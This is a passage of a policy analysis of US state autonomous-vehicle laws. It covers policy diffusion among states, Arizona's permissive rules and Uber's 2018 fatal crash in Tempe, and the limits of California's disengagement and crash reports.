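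State bans on city AV rules also spread widely. *Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning* (Bridgelall and Tolliver, 2024), a review of bills and laws in 48 states, describes these bans as a general feature of AV legislation, although published counts of states with such bans suggest that many laws lack one. A ban is very valuable to a company that plans to operate in dozens of cities. Few cities had tried to regulate AVs when states began passing these bans, so there was little evidence that city rules did any harm.

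### The case that states learned

The main study of why states adopted these laws is *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy in the American States* (Robles and Mallinson, 2024), which grew out of Pedro Robles's doctoral dissertation. It examines how much learning, as opposed to competition, drove the early adoptions.

The study combines a dyadic analysis, like the one in Volden's study of children's health insurance, with 13 interviews of officials from 12 states. These officials included chief information officers, who run state governments' computer systems. According to the summary in Penn State's *Lehigh Valley, Harrisburg professors win best research article award*, income per person, ideology and economic uncertainty all influenced adoption, and learning, not competition, primarily drove early adoption.

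Robles states the conclusion strongly: "States don't compete — they actually work together and learn from each other." Because AVs cross state lines, Robles argues, state transportation departments have to rely on one another and often develop policy together. Officials share information through intergovernmental organizations, and private companies help them understand the technology. On this account, states learn largely through these contacts and less by watching how a neighbor's law works in practice.

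Each of the three predictors could reflect either learning or competition. A richer state may adopt early because it has more staff to study the subject, or because it has a technology industry to please. Ideology may determine whose example a state follows, but it may also determine whether the state likes light regulation. Economic uncertainty fits competition at least as well as learning, since a state worried about its economy has more reason to want a new industry. Nevada was such a state in 2011. *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2011) records that the first speakers at a Nevada Legislature hearing that February, with Google's lobbyist present, talked about resolving the state's financial crisis and diversifying its economy.

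The dyadic method is also hard to apply to early AV laws because of the bias Boehmke identified. An analysis that does not correct for this bias will tend to find influence between states even if there was none.

The study therefore relies heavily on its interviews, so it matters which officials were interviewed. A chief information officer knows a lot about how departments share technical knowledge, and probably calls colleagues in other states when a new subject comes up. But legislators passed the laws, and their reasons may have been different. In Nevada, someone who interviewed only the DMV's staff would have heard about license endorsements and starting dates, while legislators in committee were asking whether the jobs would go to Nevada or Arizona.

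### What there was to learn

States could not have learned from the early laws whether they made roads safer, because almost no cars operated under them. The available evidence, such as Google's own test driving, was about the technology and not about any rule. A ride in a self-driving car might reasonably impress a legislator, but it would not help them choose between Florida's approach and California's.

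The economic motive, by contrast, is easy to document. The Las Vegas Sun wrote that California, Michigan and Florida followed Nevada after "seeing the potential economic benefits." The Eno Center for Transportation's *Adopting and Adapting State Policies for Automated Vehicles* (2017) gives two reasons for states' interest, attracting investment from AV companies and putting the technology to use. Even the claim that Nevada's law had worked was economic. Goldwater, who had lobbied for the law, told the Sun that it had had "tremendous economic impact" by bringing Nevada to technology companies' attention. A state that passed an AV law because it believed him was in a sense learning from Nevada, but it was learning that the law attracted business, and its reason for acting would have been competitive.

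Robles and Mallinson's conclusion is stronger if learning includes finding out how to write and administer a law. In 2011, legislators had no standard way to say what an autonomous vehicle was, who its driver was, or which agency should be in charge. By 2017 they had workable answers to most of these questions, many of them from each other. Florida's exclusion of driver assistance is a good example, and the general move to SAE's definitions probably is too. This knowledge is valuable because a badly drafted definition can subject ordinary cars to a permit system or leave a driverless car with no legal operator. Officials could learn this early because they didn't need to wait for crash statistics.

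Some of it even meets the strict test for regulatory learning, which requires evidence about how a rule worked. A state learned from another's experience if it fixed the wording of a rule after the other state's agency found that applicants could not tell whether they needed a permit. If a lawyer in the second state merely read the text and saw the problem, that was good drafting and required no experiment. The published history of the early laws rarely shows which of these happened. Either way, no one found out whether a human driver should be in the car or how much insurance is enough, which are the questions that state experiments are supposed to answer under the laboratory argument.

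Companies played a similarly ambiguous role. They taught officials about the technology, and for some years nobody else could have, but Google's ten-minute presentation in Nevada was both a lesson and a sales pitch. Robles and Mallinson count collaboration with companies as a channel for learning, and it can be one while also being lobbying. A company has good reason to tell a state that a neighbor's permit form is clumsy, but little reason to mention that a neighbor's strict rule caught something dangerous. Lessons from companies will therefore tend to favor lighter rules, even if they are all true.

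### Which states allow empty driver's seats, and how much else differs

Bridgelall and Tolliver asked what kind of state lets AVs run without a human backup driver. They coded the 48 contiguous states by how their AV legislation, including failed and pending bills, addressed this at the end of 2023. They then took 55 statistics about each state, from road deaths to trucking payrolls, cut them to 19 by removing raw totals and near-duplicates, and trained ten kinds of machine-learning model to predict the coding.

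In the best model, states were more likely to make the human driver optional if they had low population density, little port traffic per person, many road deaths per person and many residents per transit agency. Bridgelall and Tolliver suggest that states with dangerous roads or stretched transit may see AVs as a remedy. If so, these states were responding to their own problems, possibly without any influence from their neighbors. The study cannot test for that influence because its statistics describe conditions inside each state, not other states' actions.

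Its findings on politics are confusing. In a simple test, the researchers found no significant link between a state's party leaning and its position on backup drivers, and they conclude that the issue crosses party lines. But one of the model's most important predictors was a low number of Democratic electoral votes per million people, which is partly a measure of party because the number is zero in almost every state that voted Republican in 2020. Robles and Mallinson found that ideology did matter, but they studied the adoption of AV policy rather than the narrower question of backup drivers.

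These results deserve little weight. The models predicted poorly, as the researchers acknowledge, and a ranking of 19 factors from 48 cases could easily change if a few states changed their laws. The statistics all date from 2021, up to ten years after the laws they are meant to explain. The study is more useful for its simpler finding that most enacted measures made the backup driver optional, while most bills that required one failed. By 2023, states that had passed an AV law usually allowed the driver's seat to be empty.

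Mallinson and colleagues stress how much the laws differ in other respects. Using a national database of AV laws from 2010 to 2023, they sorted provisions into six components: commercial rules, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operator requirements, testing, and vehicle data privacy. Eighteen states had authorized testing on public roads, but only five had addressed data privacy. Georgia does not require a person to have a driver's license while the automated system is engaged, whereas New York and North Carolina require a license for testing. California clearly led in the number of new policies, but not on every component.

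The laws vary less than they seem to, partly because the survey groups together laws on different subjects. Under commercial rules, it includes a Connecticut provision that lets the transportation commissioner enter private land to restore rail or transit service, and Indiana's changes to truck fuel taxes. Neither covers the same subject as Alabama's rules for convoys of trucks. FBT Gibbons also found that the laws allowing driverless deployment share the same few core conditions. States seem to have settled on these conditions, then added or left out other provisions as they saw fit.

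Privacy rules were rare, and Mallinson and colleagues offer several possible reasons. One is that such rules take time, money and expertise to develop, so other states are less likely to reproduce them. A legislature can copy a definition or a ban on city rules with almost no effort. If effort decides what spreads, the provisions that are easiest to copy will reach the most states, whether or not they work.

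On a few questions, the states did set up something like an experiment. Florida, like Nevada before it, exempted people operating AVs from its limits on using a phone at the wheel, on the theory that they had less need to watch the road. California restricted their use of wireless devices. The difference matters for safety whenever a test car depends on a person to take over. Comparing the two approaches would have been simple in principle, but it would have required records of what the people behind the wheel were doing in each state when their cars got into trouble.

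## Arizona, Uber's move from California and the death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while a television show was streaming on its safety driver's phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot write rules, reconstructed the crash almost second by second. The case is also the clearest example of a company changing states over a permit. Uber had refused to apply for one in California and moved cars from there to Arizona fifteen months before the crash.

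### A state with no permit to apply for

Arizona began with an executive order rather than a statute. Governor Doug Ducey signed it in August 2015 and told state agencies to support AV testing on public roads. The Department of Energy's summary of the order, *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, lists one condition on the driving itself, that a licensed person working for the company monitor and operate the vehicle. That person did not have to be inside it, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and companies did not have to submit an application. A state transportation official told a reporter that a test car needed only to be "a registered, insured vehicle just like anybody else."

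The order also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, with a chair from the governor's office. The Arizona Department of Transportation described the committee's job as advising agencies on how best to advance testing. Phoenix New Times found that it had met once, or perhaps twice. Arizona's permissive rules could therefore be compared with California's, but the state had not arranged for anyone to track the results.

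### Uber leaves San Francisco and comes back

In December 2016 Uber started a self-driving pilot in San Francisco without the state's $150 test permit. Uber argued that its cars did not meet California's definition of an autonomous vehicle because they needed constant monitoring by a person (Fortune, 2017). It was trying to use the exclusion for driver assistance to exempt a car meant to drive itself. On Uber's reading, any company could have avoided the permit by putting a safety driver in the car, although California had created the permit for self-driving cars with safety drivers. By March 2017, 26 other companies had the permit.

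After a week, California's DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 Uber cars. It said it had issued them improperly because the cars were not properly marked as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). KQED reported that Uber had already warned it might go somewhere with friendlier rules. Uber shipped the cars to Arizona.

Ducey publicized Uber's move, saying that companies were "fleeing California" and putting up a welcome banner near the state Capitol, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Uber decision could have big impact on Arizona*. In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation said the state was ideal partly because it required no special permits, and hoped that more companies would follow.

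Uber's move to Arizona was smaller than the ceremony suggested. Emails between Uber and the governor's office show that the company had been testing there since August 2016, four months before its dispute with California (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Did Governor allow Uber to test self-driving cars in secret?*). ABC15 reported that the governor's office denied that the testing was secret. Uber also applied for the California permit it had refused to get, and on March 8, 2017, within eleven weeks of Uber pulling its cars from the state, the DMV allowed it to test two. Carolyn Said's *Uber Won't Renew Driverless Permit in California After Fatal Crash* reports that Uber had about 20 cars in San Francisco a year later.

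Uber's move to Arizona was forum shopping, but it did not start a race to the bottom. Arizona had set its rules sixteen months before Uber's dispute with the California DMV and did not loosen them to attract Uber. California kept its permit requirement. Arizona did gain jobs. By March 2018, Uber's Tempe center had 254 safety drivers, 16 supervisors and 40 test vehicles.

On March 1, 2018, Ducey signed an order requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met federal standards, could reach a safe state after a failure, and complied with registration, licensing and insurance rules. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the operator could receive a traffic citation even if it was a corporation. The NTSB found that the transportation department had no process for checking the written statements. Companies that kept a person in the car did not have to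 submit a statement, and Uber never submitted one.

### The crash on Mill Avenue

At 9:58 on a Sunday night, seventeen days after Ducey signed the new order, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, outside any crosswalk. The test vehicle, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's automated driving system, was approaching her at about 44 miles per hour and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB's timeline, simplified here, comes from the system's data.

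| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "other" and "vehicle"; the system predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other," partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
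| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turns the wheel, at 39 miles per hour |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though the company knew people did this and trained its safety drivers for jaywalkers with motorized dummies on a closed course.

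Uber had built in the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second for the danger to pass or for the safety driver to act. It then braked hard only if it could avoid the collision completely by braking within its set limits. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

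The Volvo had come from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched these off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with the factory system on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle and assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

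With those protections gone, Uber was relying on the safety driver. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

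It also treated her distraction as a predictable result of the job. Research in aviation and other industries has found that people are bad at watching automated systems and get worse as the systems fail less often. The safety driver had completed this route 73 times. Uber originally put two people in each car but cut this to one in the fall of 2017, after a tablet made it easier to record problems. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two.

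Uber had cameras facing its safety drivers but seldom reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed three contributing factors, which were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing." The finding that a state's light rules contributed to a death gave other states the kind of evidence that the laboratory argument depends on.

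### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB issued six recommendations in November 2019. The statuses below come from its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which notes when the agency has closed a recommendation.

| Addressed to | What the NTSB asked for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (two) | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads, and evaluate each one | NHTSA declined to require them in March 2020; no closing date |
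| Arizona (two) | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive safety drivers, and have experts review it before granting a permit | No closing date |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures | Closed December 2020 |
| Uber | Finish building a formal system for managing safety | Closed April 2024 |

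The NTSB closing a recommendation does not show that anyone became safer. The association, which represents state and local motor vehicle officials, only had to inform and encourage its members, so it could do everything the NTSB asked without any state changing a rule. Another developer had acquired Uber's program before the NTSB closed the recommendation to Uber.

NHTSA's refusal mattered more for the states. In its guidance, NHTSA asked developers to describe their approach to safety in a voluntary report, but it did not evaluate the reports. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, while California had issued 62 test permits. The NTSB thought that federal reviews would help states that lacked the expertise to judge a company's plans. NHTSA (2020) replied that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to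 advance transparency and safety. Nearly five years later, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a national program for evaluating AVs, which would also be voluntary.

### Who changed a rule because of the death

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2018), he called the crash "an unquestionable failure to comply" with his expectation that companies put public safety first. But that expectation was not a rule. Neither of Arizona's orders had specified how companies should supervise safety drivers, and the suspension did not change that. In November 2019 the NTSB pointed out that any other developer could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

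Ducey signed another order in October 2018, creating an institute to research AVs and help the state develop policy. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the March 2018 order into statute, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. That order came before the crash, so the provisions taken from it could not have been written in response to the crash. Legislators may have kept them because of how they had worked, but there is no sign of that in the department's account.

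The best evidence that states learned from the crash comes from Pennsylvania. Uber's self-driving unit was based in Pittsburgh and tested there, but the state had no guidance on testing when Herzberg died. It published some in July 2018. Members of the task force that wrote the guidance told the NTSB that the crash and how Uber had conducted its testing significantly influenced it.

Pennsylvania required developers to explain how they would deal with tired or inattentive safety drivers. To test on roads with speed limits above 25 mph, they needed either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a single safety driver. In Tempe, Uber had been using one person on a road with a 45 mph limit. Pennsylvania adopted a provision to address this failure in another state, and explained why, within four months and long before the NTSB finished its report.

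This example has some limits. Pennsylvania had set up its task force in 2016, so some guidance was probably coming anyway, and the crash mainly changed what it said. The process was also voluntary, although all six developers testing in the state applied. Pennsylvania learned mainly from Uber's testing practices, and only indirectly from Arizona's decision not to ask about them.

The NTSB names no other state that rewrote its rules because of the crash, and 21 states still had no rules on testing in June 2019. Said reported that California's DMV told Uber any new application would have to address the findings of the crash investigations, but the DMV could require this under its existing permit system. In April 2018, California went ahead with new rules allowing tests without a safety driver. In Tempe, a decorative brick X on the median where Herzberg crossed had looked like a footpath, and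 the city replaced it with rocks and added more signs telling people not to cross.

Uber changed more than any government did. It suspended all testing the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed that December only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each car carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The company kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and revised its software to track an object's earlier positions and account for jaywalking. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

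The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, urged the rest of the industry to follow. "You do not have to have the crash first," he said, according to Transport Topics. By late 2019 every developer testing in Pennsylvania had two people in its cars, which was more than the guidance required. It is unclear how much the crash contributed to this, since some companies had already been using two people before it.

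### Whether a California permit would have prevented it

When Herzberg died, Uber had held a California permit for a year and was testing the same model of car, with the same driving system, in San Francisco. If California's process could have exposed the faults in Uber's testing, regulators there had already had a chance to find them. It is therefore hard to blame her death on Uber's escape from California's rules.

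According to the NTSB, California's conditions for testing with a safety driver included special training, active monitoring of the vehicle, earlier testing in a controlled setting, and reports of crashes and disengagements. Uber could plausibly have met them in Tempe. Its safety driver had completed a training program of at least three weeks, and company policy required her to watch the road and banned phones. None of the listed conditions required a second person, a check that safety drivers were paying attention, or a working factory braking system.

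California's public reports might have helped more. The New York Times found that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo was reporting about 5,600 miles between interventions in California. These figures may not count the same events, but a gap that large would have given any regulator a reason to ask questions. However, the reports were annual, and Uber had not yet had to file one after a year with a permit. The company denied that the reporting requirement played any part in its decision to let the permit lapse after the crash.

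A stricter review could have made a difference. An official who knew that Uber planned to remove the second person from its cars might have asked how it would keep the remaining one alert. Pennsylvania's reviewers later asked for more information from all six companies that applied, so officials do ask questions when they have an application to review. But those reviews came after Herzberg's death, when the officials already knew what to ask about. The NTSB believed thorough reviews would make testing safer and criticized Arizona for not having them. It also acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules worked, and that California's and Pennsylvania's might not be the best approach.

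### Arizona's defense

Ducey maintained that welcoming innovation with fewer regulations did not mean putting people at risk. His position is defensible. Arizona already prohibited drivers from watching video, and Uber's own policy prohibited its safety drivers from using phones, so another rule against distraction might have achieved little. Other companies tested under the same light rules with two people in the car. The state also removed Uber in just over a week without needing a permit system.

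Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo had obtained a permit to run a ride service in Arizona shortly before the March 2018 order. Phoenix became one of Waymo's established markets, and driverless trucks now operate in the state as well. If Arizona had halted all testing in response to one company's failure, it might have lost years of useful service and the evidence that service produced.

But this growth is weak evidence that Arizona's rules were safe. It shows that a capable company can build a large service under them, and Waymo has also done so under California's stricter rules. The NTSB was worried about a company with poor safety practices, and Arizona's main protection against such a company was to suspend it after something went wrong. An application requirement would probably have been a small burden for Waymo, which already dealt with one in California.

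Arizona appears to have kept its approach. The Arizona Department of Transportation's timeline of AV measures ends with a 2022 law on small, low-speed electric vehicles that carry no people, though the page may be out of date. The July 2026 IIHS table still shows no licensed-driver requirement for AVs in Arizona.

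## California's test permits and public reports

California required every company with a test permit to report its crashes and file an annual count of disengagements, the times a test vehicle left automated mode. The state published both. Arizona did not require companies to tell the state how their tests were going. Claims Journal (2020) called California's annual figures the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. Other governments were therefore more likely to learn from California's AV program than from any other state's.

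### From test permits to paid rides

The California DMV's first rules took effect in September 2014 and covered only testing with a safety driver. The legislature had wanted rules for public use by the start of 2015, but they took three years longer. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones* lists a first draft in December 2015, a revised draft in 2016, a formal proposal in March 2017 and two more revisions that fall. From April 2, 2018, companies could apply to test without a safety driver or to deploy their vehicles for the public. By then 50 companies held permits to test with a safety driver, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

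A permit to test with a safety driver is valid statewide. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, a driverless permit covers only the area and conditions the company has specified. Akin Gump's *Overview of California's Final Autonomous Vehicle Testing* notes that the 2018 rules were among the first in the country to address the personal information autonomous vehicles collect.

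To carry passengers in autonomous vehicles (AVs), a company needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) as well as one from the DMV. The CPUC's first AV programs, which began in 2018, were pilots in which companies could not charge fares. Its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) added two programs with fares, one for cars with safety drivers and one for cars without. Applicants needed a DMV deployment permit first. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, driverless applicants also had to file a plan for protecting their passengers. The first of the new permits, described in Mondaq's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits*, went to Cruise and Waymo on February 28, 2022, for service with a safety driver in the car.

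| Permit | What it allowed | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| DMV testing with a safety driver (2014) | Testing throughout the state | Crashes within 10 days; disengagements and miles every year |
| DMV driverless testing (2018) | Testing without a safety driver in an approved area | The same |
| DMV deployment (2018) | Public use in an approved area | Neither crashes nor disengagements |
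| CPUC pilot (2018) | Free passenger rides | Quarterly data, including miles, waiting time, occupancy and wheelchair-accessible rides |
| CPUC deployment (2020) | Paid passenger rides | More detailed quarterly data |

The biggest gap was in the DMV's deployment permit. Once a company moved its vehicles from testing to deployment, it no longer had to report their crashes to the DMV, even though it was then likely to be putting more cars on the road without anyone to take over. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected when the rules came out, Automotive Testing Technology International reported. A likely reason for the gap, based on the findings of the 2024 California bill *AB3061*, is that the DMV wrote the rules mainly with individually owned AVs in mind, and the industry later turned to robotaxis.

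### Why the disengagement figures mislead

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company had to count a disengagement when its technology failed or when safe operation required the safety driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, who or what ended automated driving, and the cause in plain language. It also reported how many miles each vehicle drove itself each month.

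Almost everyone who used the reports divided the miles by the disengagements. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* compared Waymo's 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles with 178 in 3,125 miles for Delphi, an auto-parts supplier. That is about 5,100 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 18 for Delphi. For 2019, Waymo reported 13,219 miles per disengagement, Cruise 12,221, Zoox about 1,700 and Apple 118. The DMV said the reports were not meant for comparing companies, but it published them in a form that encouraged the comparison.

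Companies had a good deal of freedom in what they counted. They had to judge whether safe operation "required" a takeover, and they could do so afterward by simulating what the car would have done without it. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed counting disengagements regardless of what later simulations showed, which suggests that some companies had been leaving out takeovers that looked unnecessary in simulation.

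The figure also depended on how cautious the safety drivers were. Consumer Watchdog reported that some of Waymo's drivers had taken over in heavy pedestrian traffic or as a precaution near a cyclist. A company that encourages this will report more disengagements than one that tells its drivers to wait, though its testing is probably safer. Judging companies by this rate could therefore make testing less safe, a serious concern after the death in Tempe. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving team and then ran the AV developer Aurora, told Claims Journal that it creates an "odd incentive" for drivers, who feel pressure over when to step in.

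A company could also report very little driving. Tesla's report for 2019 covered only one 12-mile trip around its headquarters, with no disengagements. The reports excluded testing on private roads, in simulation and in other states.

### How different routes can reverse a ranking

Even if two companies count disengagements the same way and have equally cautious drivers, the one with the worse system can have a lower disengagement rate if it tests more on highways, because city streets produce more disengagements. In this invented example, each fleet drives 100,000 miles.

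| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| City miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 500 |
| Highway miles | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Highway miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Total disengagements | 91 | 38 |
| **Overall miles per disengagement** | **1,099** | **2,632** |

Fleet A goes twice as far between disengagements as Fleet B, both in the city and on the highway. But Fleet B's overall figure is more than twice as high as Fleet A's because Fleet B drove mostly on the highway, where driving is easier. If both fleets had split their miles evenly between city and highway, A would have had 55 disengagements, or one every 1,818 miles, and B would have had 110, or one every 909 miles.

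California's reports did not contain enough information to correct for this. Companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but only the total miles for each vehicle. A regulator would have seen 90 city disengagements for A and 20 for B, without knowing that A had driven nine times as far in the city. Cruise's and Waymo's nearly equal figures for 2019 don't show which had the better system, because Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco that year, while Waymo also tested in suburbs or on freeways.

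The reports were more useful for spotting large gaps between companies. A gap as wide as the one between Uber and Waymo before the Tempe crash is hard to explain by routes alone. The written causes were also informative. Buckley and colleagues credit the reports with helping to identify problems that many companies shared, such as difficulty perceiving and planning for complex city streets.

### What the DMV learned from its reports

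The DMV says it used disengagement reports to start conversations with companies about problems and how they were fixing them. That is sensible supervision, but the department learned about the companies, not about its own rules.

State law required California's DMV to write rules for the public use of driverless cars, and the department's timeline shows it had been drafting them since 2015. That makes it less likely that a steady disengagement rate prompted the state to allow testing without a safety driver in 2018, as Brookings had suggested it may have. The reports could still have affected the details or timing of the rules.

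In April 2025, the California DMV proposed making disengagement reports monthly and extending them to more events. Companies objected that many disengagements were routine, and the DMV dropped the reports from the rules it adopted in 2026. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights."

It is hard to tell whether California gave up its best-known AV rule because it learned that the rule produced poor evidence or because it gave way to the industry. Critics had been making that point about the evidence for years, yet the DMV proposed expanding the reports only a year before giving up the rule. It changed its mind in response to comments from the companies that had to file the reports. The companies had a good argument, and the department may have accepted it on the merits.

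### What crash reports can show

Crash reports are better material for research because a company has less freedom to decide whether a crash happened. Companies testing in California had to report any collision that caused property damage, injury or death, name the parties and describe what happened. The California DMV had received 915 of these reports by January 9, 2026. It publishes them individually, by company and date, so researchers have to assemble the data by hand. Anyone who wants a report from before 2019 must request it by manufacturer and crash date, which requires already knowing about the crash.

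Researchers can use the crash reports to learn how test vehicles typically crash, such as whether other drivers often hit them from behind or whether crashes are especially common during turns. They can also estimate crashes per mile of testing, using the mileage in the annual disengagement reports.

It is hard to tell from California's crash reports whether AVs are safer than human drivers. AV companies had to report minor damage that ordinary drivers often don't report, as under Nevada's $750 threshold, which makes AVs look worse. Safety drivers make AVs look better because they prevent some crashes the system would have had alone.

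Deaths in testing are too rare to show whether AVs are safer than human drivers. The 62 companies that had to report for 2019 together drove nearly 2.9 million miles in automated mode. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused about 0.03 deaths over that distance. A year of testing without a death was therefore to be expected, even if the AVs had been several times as dangerous as human drivers.

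### The federal crash-reporting order

In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies nationwide to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Buckley and colleagues describe a later version of this Standing General Order, which gives a company one day to report a crash that kills someone or sends them to a hospital, and five days if a vehicle needs towing or an airbag opens. Companies report other covered crashes monthly. From July 2021 through December 2025, they reported nearly 2,000 crashes involving automated driving systems. More than 150 caused injuries, and two involved deaths, although news reports did not blame the automated vehicles for either.

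The order covers vehicles in commercial service, so it filled the gap left by California's deployment permit. It also gave states without their own reporting rules a record of crashes on their roads, in the same format for every state.

However, NHTSA's order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. If companies report four times as many crashes in one state as in another, they may be driving four times as much there. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Another state would need these details to work out why a crash happened and whether its own rules would have prevented it.

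California had required crash reports for seven years when NHTSA ordered companies to file them in 2021. NHTSA could have learned from California's example, but the similarity alone doesn't show that it did. There is better evidence that NHTSA influenced California, where companies testing cars had been filing similar reports with both governments and the 2026 rules adopted the federal format. California will keep using that format even if NHTSA withdraws its order, which would be fairly easy because the order isn't a regulation.

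### Cities without permits or data

San Francisco had driverless cars on its streets but could not issue or refuse their permits. State agencies made those decisions, and the city could only comment. In 2020 SFMTA supported the CPUC's plans to collect data on individual trips and to require a commission vote on each deployment application. A year later, three city and county bodies commented on Cruise's application for driverless service. Cruise's *Reply to Protest and Comments to Application for Driverless Deployment Permit* (2021) argued that the application already met the commission's requirements.

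The state's data did not cover what the city most urgently needed to know. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* shows that companies in the pilots reported details such as how far a car drove to pick someone up. This is useful for studying traffic and access, but a fire chief needs to know how often driverless cars block the road. The DMV began hearing about cars stopped in traffic as driverless operations grew in 2021 and 2022, but companies did not have to report these stoppages to either agency. The San Francisco Fire Department kept its own record, with about 55 reports between April 2022 and August 2023.

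The CPUC changed its rules in November 2024 to require companies with more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter to report when their cars stopped and failed to move on. The CPUC acknowledged that its programs had not previously collected this information, so its quarterly reports could not have revealed the problem. Matthew Baker, the commissioner in charge, said the new requirements were "informed by millions of miles of experience," according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. The change is a good example of a state learning from its own experience, since the commission found a specific gap and wrote a rule to fill it.

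San Francisco repeated its complaint in comments on the DMV's recent rewrite. SFMTA objected that companies would only have to certify that they answered emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, and it asked for monthly figures on how long companies actually took to answer.

### The companies' complaint about cost

Companies argued that the reports took time and revealed little. Operators told Buckley and colleagues that elaborate reporting requirements made a place less attractive to them, and none would commit to being more transparent. The DMV later accepted some of these complaints. For example, it dropped a plan to require that companies' permit applications explain every instance of hard braking, because someone would have had to review each one by hand.

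A driverless testing permit cost only $3,600. Staff time was a more reasonable complaint, especially when companies had to report the same crash twice. Companies were probably also concerned about bad publicity. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in AVs, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous," because companies were not adequately explaining their disengagements.

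Claims Journal also reported that Arizona and Florida had become testing hubs partly because they did not require disclosure. If so, some companies were choosing states to avoid disclosure. But the number of companies with California test permits grew from 50 in early 2018 to about 62 by the end of 2019, so the reporting requirement evidently did not keep many companies out.

California's ban on testing trucks had a clearer effect. In 2019 the DMV proposed allowing tests of light delivery vehicles, leaving heavy trucks for later. It said its rules had "forced" some truck developers to test in other states, according to Streetsblog California's *CA DMV Releases Proposed Regulations for Testing Autonomous Trucks on Public Roads* (2019). A regulator citing lost business as a reason to loosen a rule is evidence of competition between states, although one loosened restriction is not a race to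 the bottom.

### Whether other states rode free

Most of the states that had authorized AV testing or operation by the time of MultiState's undated overview used a permit model that California had developed, but they let companies certify their own compliance or supervised them less closely. They copied the part that was cheap to administer and left out much of the rest. They may have done so because they wanted to attract the industry and knew that companies disliked reporting. That explanation is simpler than the alternative, which is that they studied California's reports and learned that they weren't worth the trouble.

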